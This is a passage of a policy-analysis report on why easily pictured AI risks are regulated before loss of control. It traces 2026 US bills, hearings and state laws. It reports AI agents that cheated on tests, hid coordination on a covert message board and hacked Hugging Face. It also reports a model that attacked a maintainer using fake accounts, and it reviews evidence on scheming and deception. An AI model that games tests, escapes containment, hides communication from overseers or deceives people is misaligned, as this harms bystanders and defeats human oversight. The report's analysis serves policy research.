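| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

Stelling and colleagues found safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry. Companies typically described open research questions where they should have specified measures. The researchers also found that most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already identified, and concentrated on set categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks. People in the fault-tree experiments similarly gave too little weight to causes missing from the diagram they were shown, though the companies chose their categories themselves.

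The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company that monitors its models closely gets no credit if its framework doesn't mention the monitoring. The researchers work for SaferAI, which promotes the approach to risk management behind the criteria, and the companies never agreed to that standard. The low overall scores are therefore less informative than the comparison between risks. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite and the safeguards for Astra, so its finding on loss of control may now be too harsh for those two companies.

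### What the largest companies mention

Most large companies have no frontier safety framework because they don't build frontier models. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for any public statement that recognised an AI risk as real or relevant, which is much less demanding than a framework. They studied 539 documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, including an annual report from each. A language model coded the relevant passages against the 24 risks used in the study of federal documents, and people checked every classification.

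Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62 per cent of the largest 1,000. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Almost no company mentioned the concentration of power, an AI race or dangerous capabilities, although the experts in the earlier survey considered these among the most severe.

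The pattern was the same among companies that develop general-purpose AI, of which 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination and 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment. Discrimination has victims, laws against it and a history of lawsuits, so a company's lawyers have good reason to mention it in an annual report whether or not anyone finds it easy to picture. They have had little reason to mention misalignment.

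The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that have written most about misalignment, because Saeri and colleagues chose it by stock-market value in December 2025, when neither was listed. The 15 per cent therefore describes companies such as the big technology groups, for which general-purpose models are one business among many. There are so few of these companies that one or two more acknowledgements would change the figure noticeably.

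## What changed in policy after AI models acted outside their developers' control in 2026?

In July 2026, two tests of AI models went wrong and affected people who had no part in them. Until then, people who warned officials about loss of control had relied mostly on experiments and arguments. Neither incident was a loss of control in the strict sense, because people could still stop the models, but each gave officials a real example to picture. The months since July are therefore a test of whether risks that are easier to picture are regulated sooner. If they are, loss of control should have entered policy texts after the incidents, and the kind people had just seen should have entered sooner than kinds that are slower or better hidden.

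### Two tests that went wrong

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack into software, using isolated computers and fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on an unreleased research model found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Starting on 10 July, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the tests. They obtained some private data there and also attacked OpenAI's own research network. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and it disclosed its part in the attack two days later.

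The agents rarely gave up, even on exercises that may have had no solution. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly believed the grading would also check how they had found it.

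Training seems to have been part of the cause, as in the invented scenario of the model that weakens human review. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training then reinforced it.

Other parts of the incident are harder to picture than a break-in. The agents divided up the work, and some abandoned their own exercises to collect access that might help the group. They also took goals from one another. When one agent paused because it thought its next step was unauthorised, another wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The incident also developed slowly. The first message dates from 12 May. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the board later that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about it.

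Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the person who maintained it. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often if told that the target was a real person with no part in the test. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

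### Bills that were nearly finished

The White House first responded on 23 July by saying that it was monitoring the OpenAI incident, as Revell (2026) reports in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. Members of the House of Representatives presented two bills the same day. One, from Ted Lieu and colleagues in both parties, would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

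The other was the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In a release from Trahan's office, co-sponsor Erin Houchin called the OpenAI models' escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Trahan called the attack a preview of the catastrophic risk that AI can pose.

The incident can't explain much of the bill, however. The printed text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dates from the morning of 22 July, within about a day of OpenAI's disclosure, and grew out of a draft from early June. Its sponsors had a proposal almost ready when the incident made people want one, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

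Earlier bills had also named loss of control. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The department would have to report to Congress on self-replication and scheming as well as weapons, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* says the programme would also assess systems that might modify themselves to get around human control. The Senate has never debated the bill on the floor.

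*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared American proposals up to June 2026 and found that all of them covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most also covered loss of control. This is weak evidence that risks that are easy to picture are regulated first, since loss of control was the only one of these risks that some proposals left out. But because most proposals included it, the incidents could add little to a typical bill's list of risks.

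The June draft, which the House published as *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), already addressed loss of control, and the head of a safety group praised it for that, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Comparing the draft with the July bill shows what changed. The details of the June draft come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and from *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong.

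| Provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm must come from a single incident | No | Yes |
| A model deceiving its developer is a reportable incident | No | Yes, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control is reportable even if nobody is hurt | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

The clause on deception made the bill broader, and the single-incident limit made it narrower. Both closely follow California's SB 53, which suggests that the drafters were copying a state law rather than reacting to the news. Only the shorter deadline looks like a response to an event that a company might have kept quiet about, but New York's law already had the same 72-hour deadline.

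The June draft already contained the clause that matters most for an event like the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under either federal text, but probably not under SB 53's loss-of-control clause, which requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or injury. However, the FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, does not define "loss of control".

### A resignation and a month of talks

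The July rush did not last. In early September, the Senate was still on its summer break, and Irwin found little work on AI bills in Congress (*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, 2026). She also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's models had hacked into a German website in May and used it as a message board, and that company officials had known for weeks without saying so.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that week. The bill would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). It goes further than any other federal proposal in trying to prevent a danger that nobody has yet seen. Casar has since made a narrower ban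 on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, his priority for the next Congress.

A few days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. His warning spread widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

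Coxon's resignation seems to have moved some senators more than the attack had. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that people familiar with the talks told the news site Semafor that the resignation was the main motive. The anonymous sources may have been repeating the week's news. If they were right, a warning about the future influenced the senators more than a real break-in seven weeks earlier. If the resignation still fits the theory because a researcher giving up his job over a danger is easy to picture, then almost any event that gets attention would count as support.

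In California, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by January 2028, independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and protects the public from unregistered ones. Neither law includes the shutdown requirement of the vetoed SB 1047. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the incidents may have helped them pass but did not inspire them. The laws favour neither risk, because an independent assessor can check whether a model would help with bioweapons as easily as whether it shows signs of deception.

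In Washington, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "hoax", but on 29 September he signed an accord on the safety of frontier models with the heads of the leading companies. The companies agreed to voluntary testing. The White House had been planning a voluntary scheme since its executive order of 2 June and had shown some companies an outline by August. The incidents can therefore explain the accord's timing, and perhaps its prominence, better than the idea behind it.

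### The hearing on rogue AI

On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Hawley said he was unsure whether AI would cause human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by agents, and he listed recent ones on US government agencies. This concern is narrower than those in his 2025 bill, which named scheming and self-replication. The incident may have drawn his attention to the part of the problem that people had seen, although a homeland security subcommittee would also naturally focus on cyberattacks on government systems.

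LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the witnesses tried to broaden the discussion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, said about 1,000 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and expected future swarms to be hundreds of times larger. He wanted companies to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to alignment and control. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, warned that models increasingly recognise tests and could become "competent schemers". He proposed giving independent researchers the same access as employees to models still in development.

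Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested letting victims sue developers under the federal computer crime law and holding developers strictly liable for serious injuries or deaths linked to an AI cyberattack. Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act, with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents are responsible for hacking. Of the federal proposals, this one follows most clearly from the Hugging Face attack, because it covers what OpenAI's agents did. It would not apply to a model that quietly weakened its own monitoring without breaking into anything.

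### From October to the December bills

The White House set up a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", and told Emil Michael, an official, to set up ways to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The June executive order had covered only cyberattacks, whereas the report was also to cover biosecurity and model control.

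In early December, the Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline is far sooner than any in California's new laws, but Congress has not passed a penalty for missing it. The short deadline shows how quickly an administration can act when companies are already cooperating.

By then, Congress had three detailed bills on frontier AI: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before each release, and SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal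 use.

SAFE does the most to address gradual loss of control. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" in their development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would not take effect until 18 months after passage, but the government could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

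### Which kind of loss of control entered

The table lists the main American measures since July.

| Measure | Date | Treatment of loss of control | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill-switch bill | 23 July | Shutdown of a model in an emergency | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July, revised November | Evading control and deceiving developers; self-improvement added in November | Proposed |
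| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | Ban on superintelligence and its precursors | Proposed |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | 9 September | No rule of its own; outside assessors and auditors | Enacted in California |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary testing | Agreed, not binding |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced by 1 October | Penalties for hacking by agents | Planned |
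| MONITOR Act | 3 December | Approval before release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | December | Human oversight, limits on pace, liability for unintended actions | Discussion draft |
| Audit deadline | Due 31 December | External safety auditors | Set by the White House |

Congress responded fastest to agents that hack, with an investigation, a hearing and a planned bill within about ten weeks. The kill switch also suits that kind of failure, but only when somebody notices the failure. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages for more than two months before the alert of 19 July. A kill switch would have been useless for most of that time, because the people who could have used it did not know there was anything to stop.

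SB 53 and the 2025 Senate bill already covered deception, so its inclusion in the FRONTIER Act is weak evidence that the 2026 incidents changed policy. The British test, in which a model used fake accounts against a stranger, was the clearest real example of deception, but Houchin, Trahan and Hawley all based their arguments on the OpenAI attack. A break-in at a well-known company may be easier to explain than a model's lies to a programmer.

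Policymakers took up slow failures later and for different reasons. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the government to help pace automated AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to it. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised FRONTIER Act added self-improvement as a source of catastrophic risk in November, when a report suggested that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's own research. In both cases, legislators were responding to insiders' warnings and evidence about the pace of research, without a visible accident to show them what a slow loss of control looks like. Experts could apparently put a danger on the agenda this way, as they had at Asilomar and Bletchley.

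Policy has changed least for failures involving many agents, although OpenAI's own account is largely about one. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) mentions "rogue collusive AI agents", but the July definitions in the FRONTIER Act concern what "a frontier model" does. That wording works for a thousand copies of one company's model, but less well when agents from several companies influence one another and no single model does anything that would count as evading control. The requirement of a single incident adds to the difficulty, since the activity behind the Hugging Face attack ran from May to July. Lawmakers seem to have responded to the break-in but not to what the event showed about how agents behave in groups.

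### Other reasons for the change

Models became more capable throughout the year, which alarmed legislators before any model escaped. According to LawAI, a research institute, Trahan wrote that she supported the June draft because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The White House had also begun influencing the release of new models before July. Even without the incidents, Congress would probably have received a frontier AI bill in the summer of 2026, with most of the same definitions.

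The midterm elections of 3 November gave politicians another reason to act. Democrats won both chambers, and more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres mattered a great deal to them, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The poll combined the two subjects, so some of these voters may have been thinking of data centres' effect on their electricity bills. Leading the Future, a group that had raised more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, reported no new donations in the third quarter, while groups that favour safety rules became major campaign funders. The election probably helps to explain why none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft would have done so for three years.

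Companies lobbied for rules too. On 9 September, OpenAI publicly called for mandatory national safety requirements and emailed members of Congress to urge their passage. Its own incident may have prompted this, in which case the lobbying is partly an effect of the incident and not a separate cause. But a company facing different laws in California, New York and Illinois also has good commercial reasons to want one federal law. Hawley accused the companies of wanting to write the regulations themselves while avoiding responsibility for the damage.

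These influences are hardest to separate in the December bills, which came after all of them. Hawley's investigation and the planned liability bill are better evidence that the incidents had an effect, because both deal specifically with agents that hack. Congress has enacted nothing on loss of control since July, but four and a half months is a short time in which to pass a law. Congress took about eight months to pass one after the sulfanilamide deaths and 17 after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

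## Is ease of picturing the cause, or do other explanations fit better?

Since July 2026, Congress has responded faster to AI agents that hack than to failures that are slower or better hidden. A break-in is easier to picture, but it is also easier to prove, it is already a crime, and the government has agencies that deal with it. Any of these could explain the faster response.

### The claim in steps

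In *legible vs illegible ai safety problems*, Wei Dai moves directly from what leaders understand to what they allow. As an explanation of when governments regulate, the idea needs more steps:

1. Officials find some AI risks much easier to picture than others.
2. Officials who can picture a risk think it more likely, or at least pay more attention to it.
3. Officials regulate a risk earlier and more strictly if they think it likely or are paying attention to it.
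4. Officials would have regulated a hard-to-picture risk sooner if it had been easier to picture and otherwise the same.

Few people would dispute step 1. Step 2 rests on experiments that did not ask officials to imagine a danger and then judge it. Step 3 is doubtful when the remedy is expensive, as with climate change. Step 4, the causal claim, is the hardest to establish because easily pictured risks also tend to have other traits that favor regulation.

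### Is misuse better evidenced?

Officials may be following the evidence, since misuse has precedents and a full loss of control has none. If so, we would expect them to regulate well-documented dangers before poorly documented ones, even when the latter are easier to picture.

The most systematic assessment of the evidence on loss of control is the October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues. They looked for influential studies of eight properties that published accounts describe as necessary for loss of control. Three of them then scored each study on whether it measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the test. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority score was used. A study with any "insufficient" score counted as "speculative" evidence. Otherwise,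 mostly cautious scores made it weak evidence, and mostly reasonable scores made it strong evidence.

The table gives the results, along with what stricter or more lenient scoring might have produced.

| Property | Assessments | Judgment | Stricter | More lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: carrying out plans independently | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
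| Goal misgeneralisation: learning the wrong goal | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how training scores a model | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing what it is and when it is being tested | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
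| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Only the judgment on deception stays at least weakly plausible under even the strictest scoring. All three scorers agreed on 60 per cent of the individual scores, so another team could well have judged some properties differently. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but a biased team would probably have found stronger evidence. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that choosing influential studies also favoured striking positive results.

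The review does not cover the incidents of summer 2026, because its search for studies ended in August 2025. The incidents would matter most for the judgments on agency, reward hacking and deception, since OpenAI's agents and Claude Mythos 5 acted against real targets. The finding on situational awareness may also be out of date, now that newer models show more signs of recognising tests. Still, the scoring rules might class a real incident as "speculative", because they treat evidence from a single model in a single scenario as insufficient, a standard that suits experiments better than accidents.

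Uuk and colleagues did not score the evidence on misuse, so their review can't show that misuse is better evidenced. The evidence is clearly better for deepfakes and cyberattacks. This is less obvious for AI-assisted bioweapons, since the laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI models, and companies added safeguards because they could not rule the danger out. A study of how much AI helps people with a harmless task would probably also get a cautious score for how well its results apply to a real attack. Better evidence is therefore a good explanation for the early laws on deepfakes, but a weaker one for why American officials did more work on bioweapons than on loss of control.

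### Law, measurement, blame and agreement

Hung and colleagues favour an explanation based on existing law. They argue that risks matching an established area of regulation, such as privacy or computer security, get more mentions and more operational detail, while descriptions of other risks stay vague. If they are right, a risk that nobody can picture should still get early rules if legislators can amend an existing law to cover it.

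Their own counts support the part about mentions better than the part about detail. Privacy and security weaknesses are among the risks that federal documents mention most often, but only 26 and 22 per cent of those documents include specific measures, a much smaller share than for weapons and cyberattacks. Legal fit can also explain why documents leave a sector out. Experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30 per cent of the documents on any broad group of risks mention it, perhaps because banks already have plenty of rules. But if legal fit can explain both a lot of new law and very little, it isn't very useful unless we can use it to predict which to expect. A more testable version is that old law speeds up new law when it provides a model but leaves a gap, as laws on intimate images did for deepfakes.

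Ease of measurement is a separate advantage from good evidence, because an official can measure something, such as training compute, accurately without knowing how dangerous it is. Uplift is also easier to measure than a model's tendency to misbehave. If this explanation is right, we should expect governments to act early on any harm with a reliable statistic, even if the harm is hard to picture.

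Another possibility is that misuse has a culprit other than the developer, so rules against it meet less resistance. People who publish fake nudes of classmates, for example, have no trade association to lobby against such rules. If resistance explains the pattern, even misuse that is easy to picture should be hard to regulate when the duty falls on AI companies. SB 1047 fits this, since it was vetoed even though it named bioweapons. But the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave developers of general-purpose AI high or primary responsibility for nearly all the risks, including malicious use, where someone else does the harm.

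Finally, misuse may be regulated first because experts disagree about it less. If so, abstract risks should get rules once experts agree about them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. However, 78 per cent of those surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the groups are closer than their names suggest. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate steps serve almost any goal. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from not knowing the argument, which is close to finding the risk hard to picture.

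### Job loss and autonomous weapons

Most people can easily picture losing their job to a machine, but few laws deal with it. Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have had to state in their official notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). This gives the state information about the problem but does not protect anyone's job. Only seven of the 684 federal documents contain specific measures on inequality and job quality, the category that includes automation. Yet the experts in the Delphi study put the probability of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment by 2030 at 11 per cent, even if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions.

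Job loss is a problem for several explanations besides ease of picturing. Governments count the unemployed every month, and they have labour departments and laws on dismissal. The party responsible is usually an employer, not an AI developer. Resistance to regulation still works as an explanation if it includes resistance from employers, because limits on automation would cost businesses throughout the economy. Weak evidence also works, since it is hard to tell how many layoffs AI has caused when employers have other reasons to cut staff. Connecticut's notices may eventually make this easier to tell.

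Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision, are even easier to picture, as "killer robots", and governments have discussed them for more than a decade. But on 21 November 2026, a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the legal status of any future text remains open.

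The talks took place under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule. In 1995, they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, before armies had used them in combat. Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons are both easy to picture, and both could be banned under the same convention. The most obvious difference is that major military powers expect much more from autonomous weapons than they did from blinding lasers. Measurement may also matter, because an inspector could not easily tell from the outside whether a drone needs a human operator.

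The vivid image probably helped start the talks and keep them going. But the talks have not produced a treaty, which suggests that ease of picturing has more influence on what governments discuss than on what they agree to.

### Discrimination and concentration of power

Algorithmic discrimination is much harder to see in any single case. If a hiring program rejects a well-qualified woman, neither she nor the employer can tell from that decision whether the program treats women unfairly. But if 500 men and 500 women with similar qualifications apply, and the program selects 150 of the men and 100 of the women, the selection rates are 30 and 20 per cent, so the women's rate is two thirds of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four fifths is a warning sign of discrimination.

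Legislators had a way to measure discrimination and a body of civil rights law long before modern AI, and they acted early on algorithmic discrimination. In 2021, New York City required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Colorado passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, more than a year before California's SB 53. An Illinois law on AI in employment took effect in January 2026, and AI Law Tracker lists it as an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act. Legal fit and measurement explain this record well, but ease of picturing does not, unless one counts the individual stories politicians tell. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a supporter of Colorado's newer law describes a person who loses a job, a home or healthcare because of a machine's decision.

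Colorado's 2024 law never took effect in practice. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in April 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement. The legislature then repealed and re-enacted the law with new requirements (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The old version required users of AI systems to take steps to prevent discrimination, while the new one mainly requires notices (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

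The new version applies from 1 January 2027. A company must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one on housing or a job. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the company must explain the system's role after an unfavourable decision, and that people can correct false personal data but not the system's scores or predictions. California's rules, which start the same day, go further by generally requiring companies to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

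Business groups want to weaken Colorado's rules further. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. The state had already said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

Resistance helps explain why Colorado's law became weaker, but not why the state acted early. Ease of picturing may have influenced which requirements remained. A notice helps the rejected applicant in the supporter's story, whereas a duty to prevent discrimination addresses a pattern that appears only across many applicants. But notices are also cheaper, so it is hard to tell which reason mattered more.

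Concentration of power is the opposite case, familiar from history but almost absent from the federal documents. Competition law applies to AI companies that abuse a dominant position, but not to a government that uses AI to replace officials or soldiers who might refuse an order. Resistance is a better explanation for this neglect than expert disagreement, since the companies and governments that would have to accept limits also stand to gain power. Expert disagreement is a weaker explanation because the Delphi experts ranked this risk among the five most severe, and their average estimate for it was about as uncertain as the one for weapons.

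Hung and colleagues suggest that risks of this kind are neglected because people disagree about values and about who should benefit. That explanation could apply to job loss too. None of the main explanations includes this kind of disagreement, which is different from experts disagreeing about the facts.

### Which explanations survive?

The table shows how well each explanation fits the four cases. The entries are rough judgments, and "resistance" includes opposition from employers and governments as well as from AI developers.

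| Explanation | Job loss | Autonomous weapons | Discrimination | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of picturing | No | Explains the talks, not the lack of a treaty | Not the timing; perhaps the content | No |
| Evidence | Yes: AI's share is unclear | No: some are reportedly in use | Yes: researchers had documented biased systems | Partly |
| Legal fit | No | No: a suitable convention exists | Yes | Unclear: competition law covers part of it |
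| Measurement | Partly: layoffs are easy to count, AI's role is not | Yes | Yes | Partly: no agreed danger point |
| Resistance | Yes | Yes | Not the timing; yes for the later weakening | Yes |
| Expert agreement | Partly | Unclear | Partly: experts dispute what counts as fair | No |

No explanation fits every case. Resistance fits best, provided it covers everyone a rule would burden. The original version, about a culprit other than the developer, fits much worse because employers are the culprits in job loss. Ease of picturing fits worst, but partly because these cases are known to be awkward for it. A set that included deepfakes and the contrast between hacking agents and hidden deception would have favored it more. The table can show that ease of picturing is neither sufficient nor always necessary for early regulation, but not how much it matters on average.

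### Could picturing work through the others?

Ease of picturing might also act slowly, by creating the conditions that the other explanations describe. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security and spent heavily on defences against biological weapons. When President Biden ordered an assessment in 2023 of whether AI could help people make such weapons, he could assign it to that department. The immediate reason was that a suitable agency existed, but Congress had created it partly because of events that everyone could picture.

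A good comparison can make it quicker to fit a new risk into existing law. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, proposes that the US government treat AI models with access to sensitive information as it treats employees who might betray it. Agencies could then adapt measures they already use for staff, such as continuous evaluation and monitoring. The memo gives officials both a familiar figure, the disloyal insider, and a set of existing policies. If they adopt the proposal, it will be hard to tell whether the image or the policies persuaded them.

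Because agencies also make their subject easier to picture, a simple correlation between legibility and early regulation can't establish which came first.

### A study that could separate them

A better test would cover many risks and rate each explanation separately. The 24 types used in the studies of policy documents are too few and too broad, so researchers could divide them into perhaps 150 specific risks, such as a chatbot helping a novice grow a pathogen or a model copying its weights to an outside server. Different people should provide each rating, without knowing the purpose of the study:

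- For imaginability, members of the public and legislative staff would have five minutes to write down how each harm could happen, then rate how hard that was. Researchers would rate the outcome and the steps leading to it separately, since people can often imagine a disaster without knowing how it would come about.
- For evidence, specialists would score the best studies of every risk, including misuse, by the method of Uuk and colleagues. There should be more than three scorers per study, and the rules would need a fair way to treat real incidents.
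- For legal fit, lawyers would name the statutes and agencies that could have dealt with each harm in 2015, before most AI laws existed.
- For the remaining explanations, other experts would rate how easily an official could measure the risk, how much a rule would cost the people it restricted, and how far specialists agreed.

The researchers would then record when each country or state first proposed and first adopted a binding rule on each risk, and how detailed the rule was. They need both dates because Hung and colleagues found that some federal measures took more than a year to pass, including one that took 664 days. Laws copied from the same template should together count as little more than one law.

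A standard method for data of this kind is a hazard model, which estimates how likely a risk is to get its first rule in any year, given that it has none so far:

rate = baseline × e^(b₁ × imaginability + b₂ × evidence + b₃ × legal fit + …)

Each b measures how strongly one rating is associated with earlier regulation when the other ratings are the same. If e^b₁ were 1.5, a risk that was one point easier to picture would get its first rule at a 50 per cent higher rate. Risks with no rule yet stay in the data as cases where the wait continues. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten regulated risks per factor, so six factors would need about 60.

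The researchers should run the model with and without legal fit. If ease of picturing no longer has an effect once legal fit is added, either picturing a risk led governments to create the agencies and laws, or the agencies and laws made the risk easier to picture. Ratings collected today can't show which happened, because people have already read about the laws. Researchers could instead search earlier newspapers and parliamentary debates to see whether concrete descriptions of each harm appeared before or after the first agency took it on.

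An experiment would test the causal step more directly. Legislative staff could all read the same evidence, legal background and estimated cost for an unfamiliar AI risk, and half would also read a concrete scenario that contained no new evidence. All of them would then divide a fixed number of hearing days among several risks and choose between a study, a reporting duty and a ban. If the scenario led staff to give the risk more days but not to choose stricter rules, the result would match the history of autonomous weapons.

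## Does it matter that legible risks come first, and can law cover the rest?

Starting with the legible risks would matter little if governments dealt with every serious risk in time. Wei Dai fears that the order itself can do damage, arguing in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that solving the problems leaders can see may make a catastrophe more likely.

### Dai's argument

The argument has four steps:

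1. Company leaders and policymakers hold back an AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem.
2. When researchers solve that problem, leaders release the system sooner.
3. The problems that leaders cannot see remain, and researchers have less time to solve them.
4. Work on highly legible problems therefore does little to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and may make one more likely. Making a hidden problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

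When a reader asked for examples, Dai said that most AI companies would hold back a model that helped terrorists build bioweapons. He preferred not to name a hidden problem in the same post, because he thought most readers would misunderstand or dismiss it. One commenter who had been thinking about AI-assisted CBRN attacks said the argument made them care slightly less about preventing such attacks.

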